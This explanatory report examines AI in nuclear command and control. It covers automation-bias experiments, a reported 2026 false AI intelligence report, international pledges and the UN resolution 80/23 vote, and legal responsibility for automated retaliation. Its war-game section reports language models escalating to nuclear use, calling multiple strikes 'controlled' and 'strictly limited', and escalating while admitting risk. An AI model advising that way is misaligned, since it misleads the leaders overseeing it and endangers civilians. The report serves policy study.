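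Military training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the general public. It measured both automation bias and algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The West Point group had a more accurate view of what AI could do and was less prone to automation bias. But people at an academy do not run missile warning centers, and the study recommends testing mid-career and senior officers, who might be more or less prone to the bias.

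An experiment for an undergraduate thesis came closer to Petrov's situation. In it, 113 people each faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

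In the fifth crisis the indicators did not suggest a high risk. Some participants also saw what they believed was an AI assessment, which put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. The share of people who launched was:

- 8.8 percent among those with no AI advice
- 31.4 percent among those whose AI had been reliable in the first four crises
- 9.1 percent among those whose AI had made an obvious mistake in one of the first four crises

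Seeing the system fail once removed nearly all of its harmful influence. Exercises that include convincing machine errors could therefore be a cheap protection, if the effect lasts. But the experiment was a survey, and about two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise. It also had no group that received the same bad advice from a human expert, so participants may have been deferring to an apparent authority rather than to AI in particular. The system's influence could be weaker in a real warning center, where officers have training and know what is at stake, or stronger, because they might have seen the system work correctly for years instead of four times.

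### A false report about a Chinese ship

A mistake of this kind spread through the American military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and American forces prepared to intercept it, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Officials called off the operation after they found that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report had "almost started a war".

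Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says this appears to be a textbook example of automation bias and adds that military aircraft were already in the air. That may be right, but there is no public account of how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials discovered the error. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford wargaming specialist and former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from.

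Human oversight failed when the analyst sent the report but worked when officials checked it. The officials had time to check because a ship takes hours or days to cross a sea and boarding it requires preparation, whereas a president responding to a missile warning would have only minutes.

The error also arose outside nuclear command. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that integrating AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to other uses, including intelligence analysis. They consider nuclear states' progress towards promising human control valuable but modest. Their account is more reassuring about the launch system than about how a crisis might begin, because the false report about the ship came from intelligence analysis. A chatbot's error could start a confrontation in which a president then receives an accurate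 missile warning.

Human approval is also a weaker safeguard when people have to give it very often. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI targeting system that made errors in as many as 10 percent of cases. Nuclear warnings are much rarer, so officers have more reason to examine each one. But a nuclear assessment also draws on many routine tracks and intelligence reports, and the people who approve those could start doing so without examining them.

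### When the information is correct

A person can also make a terrible decision from accurate information. Slovic and Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that this danger would remain even if AI made no errors. Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Lin specializes in security technology.

Slovic and Lin's main evidence comes from *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 American participants. In one scenario, the United States could win a ground war with Iran, but a nuclear strike on a major city would end it sooner and prevent further American troop deaths. When participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the ground war. When others read that it would kill two million, 27.6 percent still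 preferred it. A twentyfold increase in deaths reduced support by only four percentage points. Slovic and Lin attribute this to psychic numbing, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims.

The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side, one that would kill 100,000 people and one that would kill two million. The smaller strike looked moderate by comparison, and support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent, even though support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent.

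This second result matters for decision support. Strategic Command wants AI to help it prepare options for the president faster, and the Pentagon's nuclear strategy review is expected to recommend additional limited options. Software could describe every option accurately and leave the decision to a person, yet still make a nuclear strike more likely by presenting a smaller strike beside a larger one.

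However, the experiment concerned starting a nuclear war rather than responding to a warning, and it did not involve AI. The participants were ordinary citizens with no advisers to challenge them. The results therefore support Slovic and Lin's general point about human judgment better than they predict what a president would do. Slovic and Lin conclude that institutions need safeguards against leaders' worst impulses, which requires more than keeping a human in the loop.

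### Language models in simulated crises

Decision-support software could also recommend a response. Researchers have had language models play war games to learn what the models would recommend. The results need careful reading because playing a national leader is a different task from advising one.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. That same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a scenario about a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies.

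Newer work suggests that the models differ in fairly stable ways. In 2025, Kenneth Payne of King's College London and Baptiste Alloui-Cros analysed almost 32,000 decisions in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt their results, and Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponent.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in charge of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to the regime's survival. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from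 surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

The table shows how often each model reached a given level of escalation.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts or posturing | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

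Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of the games, but this is not the rate of nuclear use. The percentages in the table also come from few cases. Each model played a leader 14 times, including both sides of the game it played against itself, so Gemini's 7 percent is a single game.

Payne programmed the software to simulate accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice, at random, with a more escalatory one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way. The title of a forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, refers to the results, which were two accidental wars and one deliberate one. The accidents were only part of the cause. GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, so it was close enough to all-out war for a small error to start one.

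GPT-5.2 was much more likely to use nuclear weapons when a game had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of the games. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched multiple nuclear strikes on the last turn, which it described as "controlled" and "strictly limited". An accident turned the strikes into all-out war. A leader who read only that description might have thought the option was cautious.

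The models' statements about their own limits were no safeguard either. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, and on the same turn escalated to a threat of strategic nuclear strikes. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing.

Several features of the experiment make these rates a poor guide to real advice. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Every game ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat compromise as defeat. No humans played the same scenarios, and developers have since released newer models.

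The study also had no human reviewing the models' choices before they took effect, although official rules rely on one. It therefore cannot show how many of those choices a human would have stopped. A more relevant test would give experienced officers a model's recommendation, some evidence against it and a few minutes to decide, then count how often they disagree with the model.

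## International pledges and the 2025 UN resolution

Governments have offered one another little on AI in nuclear command beyond a promise to keep people in control. According to the Arms Control Association, all nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have made that promise in some form, seven of the nine in total. Yet none of the nine voted for the UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems. Three voted against it and repeated their own promise in the speech explaining why.

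Differences in wording partly explain this. The pledges cover different stages between a warning and a launch, and the resolution covers more equipment than any of the pledges. The nuclear-armed states also disagree with most of the Assembly about who should set such a rule.

### The three-power pledge of 2022

In January 2021 an American advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, recommended that key states declare that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted the United States to discuss with Russia and China how AI might affect stability in a crisis.

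In August 2022, Britain, France and the United States made a broader promise to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. The promise appeared in a joint paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises those three states, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states and obliges them to pursue disarmament. The United States repeated the promise in its posture review two months later, but referred to a human "in the loop" instead of "human control and involvement".

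The American phrase is a little clearer because a person in the loop has to act, whereas a person could be "involved" just by receiving a copy of a machine's assessment. The word "control" suggests a larger role, but the paper did not define it.

Britain had also separately promised, in a June 2022 defence strategy for AI, to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. The word "political" suggests control by an elected leader, while control by any officer in the chain of command could satisfy the joint pledge.

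### The statement by Biden and Xi

Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, told reporters in 2024 that the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. He called the commitment "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior" and said he hoped all five NPT nuclear powers would adopt it.

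On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed on the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully. Russia was not a party to the statement.

The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the 2022 pledge also covers the warnings and advice that come before that decision and the steps that carry it out. China therefore made no promise about software that detects missiles, ranks targets or transmits orders. The narrower wording may have been the most that both sides would accept. This is still the only joint statement on the subject that includes China.

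### What the General Assembly demanded

Mexico proposed UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Klare (2025) writes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that it was the Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command.

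The Assembly argued in the preamble that AI-driven decision-making could weaken human oversight, distort the information leaders receive and leave them less time to respond. It added that AI systems can malfunction, produce hallucinations or be hacked, which could cause an accidental, unintended or unauthorised nuclear strike. The Assembly took note of the statement by Biden and Xi and urged other states to make similar ones. It also quoted the 2022 pledge but credited it only to France and Britain, leaving out the United States.

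The resolution has four operative paragraphs:

- The Assembly demands that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems", including those that use AI.
- It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies and doctrines. These should affirm that people will control and oversee command systems that use AI, and that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. They should also put both principles into operation. The Assembly invites these states to tell relevant forums, voluntarily and without harm to national security, how they have done it.
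- It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
- It places the subject on the agenda of its next session, which began in September 2026.

"Demands" is about as strong a verb as the Assembly can use, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind member states. It is also unclear which states the paragraph on doctrines covers. In UN documents, "nuclear-weapon States" usually means the five that the NPT recognises, so India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could argue that the Assembly was not addressing them.

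### Three texts applied to the same machines

The commitments differ in how they would treat a program that discards doubtful radar tracks without an officer reviewing them. Biden and Xi's statement permits such a program, since a person still decides whether to fire. The 2022 pledge permits it only if discarding tracks is not "critical" to informing the decision, and the three governments make that judgement themselves. Under the resolution, people have to control and oversee the program because it is part of a command system, but a government could say that testing it once a year was oversight.

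Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, in which software would authorise the response to an attack, would break both the 2022 pledge and the American promise. Defenders could argue that it is consistent with Biden and Xi's statement because the president had decided in advance. They could make the same argument about the resolution, though a machine that detects an attack and authorises a response comes very close to initiating a decision by itself.

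Russia's Perimeter, the best-known automated retaliation system in the world, probably relies on fixed rules and not on AI. The resolution's demand for human control still applies to it, because that paragraph covers every nuclear command system. But the paragraph on publishing doctrines covers only systems that integrate AI, so Russia could publish everything the Assembly asked for without mentioning Perimeter.

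None of the texts specifies when a human must exercise control. The case that matters most for automated retaliation is one in which the leadership is dead and an order still has to be sent. If a leader had switched on the system during the crisis, before the attack, the state could claim that this decision counted as human control and that it had kept its promise.

The resolution covers the most equipment, but the 2022 pledge is stricter where it applies, because it requires people to be involved in each critical action. A rule combining the two would be stricter than either, but it would need a list of critical actions, and no government has published one.

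### The vote

The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Another 22 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

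France spoke for the three Western nuclear powers. Its *Explanation of vote* (2025) gives only one reason for their vote, that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and then repeats the 2022 pledge.

This is a fair description of the text. The only benefits of AI that the resolution mentions concern disarmament, such as better verification and transparency. It does not acknowledge that AI might catch a false alarm or give a president more time. But this is a weak reason for voting no, because the 2022 pledge does not mention any benefits either, and the resolution does not forbid AI in warning systems.

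Mexico's own diplomats seem willing to acknowledge that AI could have benefits here. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports a November 2026 speech by Braulio Fausto, a disarmament adviser at Mexico's UN mission. Fausto warned that fast processing could shorten the time for decisions and leave fewer chances to calm a crisis. He also acknowledged that AI could improve leaders' awareness of a situation and identify threats more accurately. Mexico would give up little by acknowledging these benefits in a future resolution, and doing so would be an easy way to test whether the Western objection was the real one.

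Under the 2022 pledge, the three governments choose the wording and decide which actions are critical, but the resolution would have held their whole command systems to a standard written by other states and invited them to report on how they met it. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of the Singapore research school RSIS think the nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid new expectations about their conduct, which even a non-binding text can create.

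Another vote on the same day supports this reading, at least for France and Britain. The Assembly adopted a broader resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. France and Britain neither opposed it nor abstained, so their objection was to the nuclear text, not to UN discussion of military AI.

The United States also voted against the broader resolution, after supporting a similar one in 2024. Klare reports that its delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Adding a paragraph on the benefits of AI would probably not have changed that vote.

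Russia's reason was that a debate in the Assembly would be premature until the nuclear-weapon states had discussed the matter among themselves, according to RSIS. This is less persuasive because in July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice.

In comments to the UN on military AI, Russia also opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them, though it called human control an important constraint. Russia is right that these terms lack a legal definition, as does "control and oversight" in the resolution. But states usually settle definitions through negotiation, so refusing to negotiate until the terms are clear may keep them undefined.

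China abstained, although RSIS reports that its reasoning resembled that of the Western powers. Pakistan declined to support the resolution, which it considered too narrow because it dealt only with command systems and neglected other ways AI could raise nuclear risks. Pakistan also objected that the resolution overlooked how much nuclear-armed states differ in how they run these systems and in what they disclose.

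The 118 supporters also had different aims. Some worry that rules for the responsible use of AI could make nuclear weapons look acceptable. Zimbabwe (2025) explained that it had voted yes "not as a license for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons". Because of this concern, the resolution opens by calling total elimination the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use. This language helps keep the supporters united, but nuclear-armed states usually resist it, so it may also discourage them from supporting the resolution.

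### Who would have to keep the promises

"Human control" means different things in different states because they give launch authority to different people. In France, the president alone can order a nuclear strike, and the chief of the defence staff has the order carried out. The American arrangement is similar. Under such an arrangement, software that misled only the president could be enough to cause a mistaken launch decision.

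China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Chinese public documents do not make clear whether he could order their use without the other members. In India, a January 2003 government statement reserved the decision for a Political Council under the prime minister, part of the Nuclear Command Authority. It also said that ministers had approved alternate chains of command for retaliation "in all eventualities", so India has a plan for the loss of its leaders, but the details are secret.

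Pakistan's National Command Authority is also chaired by the prime minister, but the heads of the armed forces sit on it and the military runs its secretariat. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons and has published no procedure for using them. Outside analysts generally assume the prime minister would decide, perhaps with the defence minister.

A committee has more people who might question a machine's assessment, but it is also harder to assemble within minutes, which gives a state a reason to delegate authority or decide its response in advance. None of the pledges addresses this tradeoff. Some refer to a president or to political leaders, but none specifies how many people must agree, or who decides if those leaders are dead.

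| State | Who may authorise use | Stated position on AI and human control | Vote on 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions (2026) | Against |
| Russia | President, though others may have to take part | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" (2026) | Against |
| China | Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Abstained |
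| France | President | Human control and involvement in all critical actions (2022, repeated 2025) | Against |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | The same, and "human political control" at all times (2022) | Against |
| India | Political Council, chaired by the prime minister | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (2026) | Abstained |
| Pakistan | National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister | Supports human control over decisions on use and urges nuclear-armed states to endorse it | Abstained |
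| Israel | Not disclosed; presumably the prime minister | None known | Against |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un, who may delegate | None known; its law provides for an automatic strike | Against |

Three of the states with the most detailed pledges voted against the resolution, as did two that have made none. The vote is therefore a poor measure of how strong a state's pledges are or how willing it is to automate a launch, since it puts France and North Korea in the same group.

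Some of the positions are also weaker than they look in a table. Pakistan's statement praises other states' commitment but does not clearly make one for its own forces. India's position comes from a speech by its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026. China added to its 2024 statement in a white paper of November 2025, which calls for keeping "all relevant weapons systems" under human control. That sentence does not single out nuclear weapons, and its stated aim is to prevent unauthorised actions, so it does not obviously cover a machine that does exactly what its leaders have authorised.

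### What happened in 2026

Several forums discussed military AI during 2026, but little of their work directly concerned nuclear command. The subject was on the agenda for the General Assembly session that began in September, but by early December no successor to the resolution had been widely reported.

Governments restated their positions in their national reports to the NPT review conference that year. France cited the 2022 pledge under a heading on the control of nuclear weapons. The United States restated its promise in shorter wording. Russia declared, in an unofficial translation of its report, that human involvement and judgment play a decisive role, "including strict oversight at the level of the country's highest military and political leadership". This is the closest Russia has come to the statement that Dean asked for. But Perimeter is meant for when that leadership is dead, and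 the report does not specify who would then exercise the oversight.

The three Western powers had also tried to spread their wording through the summits on responsible AI in the military domain, which are held outside the UN. The *Blueprint for Action* from the 2024 summit in South Korea calls it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement, and repeats the pledge almost word for word. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it. The Arms Control Association's survey of national positions records no endorsement by Russia, China or India. The summit therefore added only Pakistan to the nuclear-armed states supporting the 2022 wording, and Pakistan later abstained on the UN resolution.

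Washington and Beijing came no closer to a second joint text on nuclear command. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports a September 2026 proposal for an American and Chinese alert system for AI safety problems that could threaten national security. If an AI system misbehaved during a crisis, such a channel might help one government assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. It is unclear whether the channel would extend to nuclear forces.

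According to the same article, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research opened a center on AI, peace and security in the summer of 2026, and its director, Robin Geiss, said that all five major nuclear powers had helped to pay for it. In October the center was preparing to launch an international forum on military AI and to consult companies on voluntary guidelines for their conduct. Geiss warned that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow, including in the nuclear domain". He added that AI is entering so many functions, including early warning, that it is hard to identify the point at which people lose control.

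Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. Four of the five had opposed resolution 80/23 less than a year before, so the funding suggests that governments that reject a UN demand may tolerate a research institute, where experts can compare definitions and nobody has to vote.

The November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons had a more formal outcome but less bearing on nuclear command. It ended with a commitment, weakened by Russian opposition, to develop regulations by 2028, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's article of the same title (2026) also mentions American opposition and notes that the agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

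These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, so even a binding result might not apply to nuclear forces. But if the negotiators agreed on a definition of human control over a drone, diplomats working on nuclear command could start from it. They would have to adapt it, because the rules for drones concern how targets are selected, and much of the danger in nuclear command lies in the warnings that come before that stage.

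States without nuclear weapons made the clearest new demand. From 30 November to 4 December, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for its members, held their first review conference in New York. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The 75 parties warned that AI in nuclear command, communication and early-warning systems could raise the risks of nuclear weapons, and called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Their declaration names early warning, while the demand in resolution 80/23 covers it only if sensors count as part of the command system.

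Libby Flatoff made a more practical proposal at the conference. In the Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), she urged the NPT parties to press the treaty's five nuclear powers to begin technical talks on "operational best practices" and to report regularly on their progress. She also told the parties that the treaty alone was not an adequate response to nuclear dangers. Her proposal addresses Russia's objection because the nuclear powers would talk among themselves first, and it avoids the American objection because exchanging good practice does not create a global regime.

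### What a non-binding text can change

Nobody can enforce any of these texts. Their effect, if they have one, comes through what officials write, say and feel obliged to explain.

The clearest evidence of influence is the spread of the phrase "informing and executing" from a 2022 joint paper to the American posture review, the 2024 summit document, the Biden administration's framework on AI, the preamble of a UN resolution and the national reports of 2026. Officials in several governments and two American administrations have kept using it. This shows that a pledge can outlast the people who made it, but it is not evidence that any engineer designed a warning system differently.

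A published promise also gives outsiders a baseline. When the 2026 American report left out the words "all actions critical to", analysts could notice and ask why, because the earlier wording was on record. Israel has published nothing, so outsiders could not detect a similar change there. The resolution's request that states publish their doctrines would make such comparisons possible for more states, and is probably the most useful paragraph in the text. A state that complied would have to put into practice what it had so far only affirmed.

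Pressure from non-nuclear states has a mixed record. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said that the December conference had already affected the nuclear powers. She cited a new British inquiry into the veterans of nuclear tests and a wider French compensation law, both from around the time of the conference. The timing does not prove that the conference caused either. People in both countries had also been asking for these measures, whereas faulty warning software has no group of victims to demand changes until it fails.

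General Assembly resolutions can help to form customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because they follow them as a matter of legal duty. The votes on the 2025 resolution make this unlikely. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that Assembly resolutions with many negative votes and abstentions fell short of establishing such a rule. The 2025 resolution is in an even weaker position because no nuclear-armed state supports it. In explaining their vote, the Western powers also rejected any argument that the treaty banning nuclear weapons contributes to customary law.

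These texts reassure rival states least, because one government cannot see whether another is keeping its promise, and checking is itself a technical problem. A state that wanted to frighten an opponent with an automated threat would also have a reason not to promise human control, or to keep its promise vague. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian research institute ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step still limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

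Mennesson and Harjani are more hopeful. They think norms can develop gradually from the resolution, and that later talks can refer to its focus on human control. They list questions those talks would have to settle, including how to define control, what counts as oversight and how to hold anyone accountable for systems that stay secret. These questions are harder than the ones the Assembly answered, and diplomats cannot resolve them without the engineers and officers who run the systems.

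Diplomats wrote all three texts, and governments can abandon their own pledges without anyone's consent. The UN General Assembly can strengthen or replace its resolution by another vote, which the nuclear-armed states can oppose but not veto. Together, the pledges allow machines to do almost everything except decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the strictest pledge reserves for humans only the steps that three governments consider critical.

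Two of the states outside the Western pledge, China and Russia, have gone further than the Assembly on responsibility. China insists in its white paper that human beings take "the ultimate responsibility", and Russia, in its comments to the UN, holds the human decision-maker responsible for a decision to use force. Neither document specifies who is responsible when the person who made the decision is dead and the machine has only carried it out.

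## Who answers for a launch decided in advance

The principle that people remain responsible for the use of force is simple to apply when a leader orders a launch and survives, but harder when a leader sets the launch conditions in advance and a machine wrongly registers them as met.

### An invented case

Suppose a nuclear-armed state is close to war with its neighbour. On Monday its president switches on a retaliation system. Months earlier he chose its response, a nuclear strike on an air base outside a city. The system launches if its software detects a nuclear explosion on national territory while all links to the capital are down, unless a duty officer stops it within five minutes.

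On Wednesday a power failure cuts the links. The president is alive but in a building with no working telephone. An hour later an ammunition depot explodes. Nobody has attacked, but the software classifies the blast as nuclear. The duty officer's screen shows only the words "attack confirmed", and he does not intervene. The missile kills 200,000 people.

| | What they knew | What they controlled | How they could have prevented the launch |
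|---|---|---|---|
| President | Engineers had tested the system only on simulated attacks, and a false alarm was possible | Whether the system was on, and its target | Leaving it off, or switching it off on Tuesday |
| Designer at the state weapons bureau | A power failure would look the same to the system as a destroyed capital | The launch rule | Requiring more evidence, such as radiation |
| Certifying official | No test had included a large conventional explosion | Whether the system entered service | Refusing to sign |
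| Supplier of the blast-recognition model | The model sometimes mistook large conventional blasts for nuclear ones, as its manual warned | The model, until delivery | Refusing to sell it for this use |
| Duty officer | Only what the screen showed | The stop button | Pressing it |

Any of the five could have prevented the launch earlier, but on Wednesday none of them had both the knowledge and the power to stop it. The supplier understood the fault but had no access to the system, and the officer who had the button couldn't check the report.

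The certifying official and the president seem most to blame, because they had days or months to think and accepted a risk they knew about. The duty officer seems least to blame, although an inquiry would probably question him first. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in his position a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system he barely controlled.

### The state and the president

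The state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the acts of a state's organs are acts of the state, even when officials exceed their instructions. The armed forces are a state organ, so if they ran the launch system, the government could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

An honest belief that an attack had happened would not help much either. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the International Court of Justice required the United States to prove that Iran had attacked it, and treated the necessity of self-defence as an objective question. A state that answered an attack that never took place would fail that test and owe reparation, though it might not pay. After an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and killed 290 people, the United States did eventually pay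 the families $61.8 million, but without admitting legal liability.

Punishing the president is more difficult. The obvious route seems to be command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. After the Second World War, an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines, although his lawyers argued that American attacks had cut him off from his units. Later law puts more weight on knowledge. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, covers a military commander who knew of his forces' crimes or "should have known", but a civilian superior only if he knew or consciously disregarded clear information.

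A president who ran the war would probably count as a military commander, and the warnings about testing could show that he should have known of the danger. But command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. A machine cannot commit a crime, and the duty officer may not have committed one either, because he honestly believed that his country was under attack.

A prosecutor could instead charge the president directly. But Article 30 of the statute normally requires that he meant to cause the result or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events, and awareness of a small risk is usually not enough. Many national courts could convict him of a lesser crime based on recklessness or negligence. His choice of target might matter more than the false alarm. If he had selected the city instead of the air base, he would have planned an attack on civilians, which is a war crime whether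 or not the other side attacks first.

Britain and France are the only nuclear-armed states that have joined the Rome Statute, though the International Criminal Court could also have jurisdiction if the missile landed in a member state.

### A machine cannot refuse

Soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its study of customary law, lists this duty as binding on every combatant, and under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, obeying a manifestly unlawful order is no defence. In 2017 General John Hyten, then commander of STRATCOM, described how this would work in an American launch. If a president gave him an illegal order, he would say so, the president would ask what would be legal, and they would work out other options.

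That conversation needs two people who can talk while the order is still pending. In the invented case, the president gave his order on Monday, when it may have looked lawful. On Wednesday nobody gave an order, and the duty officer received only a notice that the launch would go ahead unless he stopped it. The duty to refuse is written for people who receive orders, so it fits badly with an officer who can only choose whether to interrupt.

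He would also have struggled to recognise an unlawful launch. A strike on a military target in response to a nuclear attack is not unlawful on its face, and he did not know how many civilians lived nearby. The duty protects against obviously criminal orders, such as to shoot prisoners, but much less against orders that are unlawful because of facts the recipient cannot see.

Replacing the officer with a machine would remove even this protection. An engineer can program a system to reject certain targets, but that is just another rule written in advance. Soldiers sometimes refuse an order because whoever wrote it did not foresee the situation they face.

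### Judging a strike before the facts exist

States are supposed to catch some of these problems before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Software that selects and launches a nuclear response could fall under this requirement.

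The duty to review weapons has large gaps for nuclear weapons. The United States, India, Pakistan and Israel have not joined the protocol, although the Pentagon conducts legal reviews under its own rules. Britain and France joined but declared that the protocol's new rules apply only to conventional weapons. A review also assesses how a weapon would normally perform, so the certifying official could check whether the system hit its assigned targets, but not whether hitting them on a future date would be lawful.

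Older rules apply to nuclear weapons whatever a state has declared about the protocol. The UN General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and the International Court of Justice (1996) found unanimously that any use must comply with humanitarian law. The nuclear-armed states that appeared before the Court accepted, or did not dispute, that this law restricts them.

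The judges agreed much less on what this means. By eleven votes to three, they found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons. They split seven to seven on the main conclusion, which passed on the president's casting vote. It holds that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but that the Court could not decide whether it would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. Three of the seven dissenters had also voted against the finding that there is no comprehensive ban, so the even split does not mean that half the bench wanted a more permissive rule.

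The exception for survival, on which defenders of automated retaliation would rely, does not fit their case well. Retaliation cannot save a state that an attack has already destroyed, and if the attack never happened, the state's survival was not at stake.

The rule of distinction prohibits attacking civilians and using weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets. The Court thought nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with these requirements but did not say that every use would violate them. In *Deterrence and Deontology* (1985), the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that almost all the nuclear uses that strategists consider realistic would violate either distinction or proportionality, partly because even a small strike carries a high risk of escalation.

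Proportionality involves two separate tests. Force used in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate to the attack it responds to. Humanitarian law also requires that the civilian harm expected from each strike not be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated.

The president could apply neither test on Monday. He did not know whether an attack would involve one warhead or several hundred. His planners had estimated that the strike on the air base would kill 20,000 civilians and destroy 30 bombers. Many lawyers would doubt that even those figures made the strike proportionate. By Wednesday the bombers had flown elsewhere and refugees from the border had crowded into the city. The expected deaths had risen tenfold and the military advantage had nearly disappeared, but the system carried out the same order.

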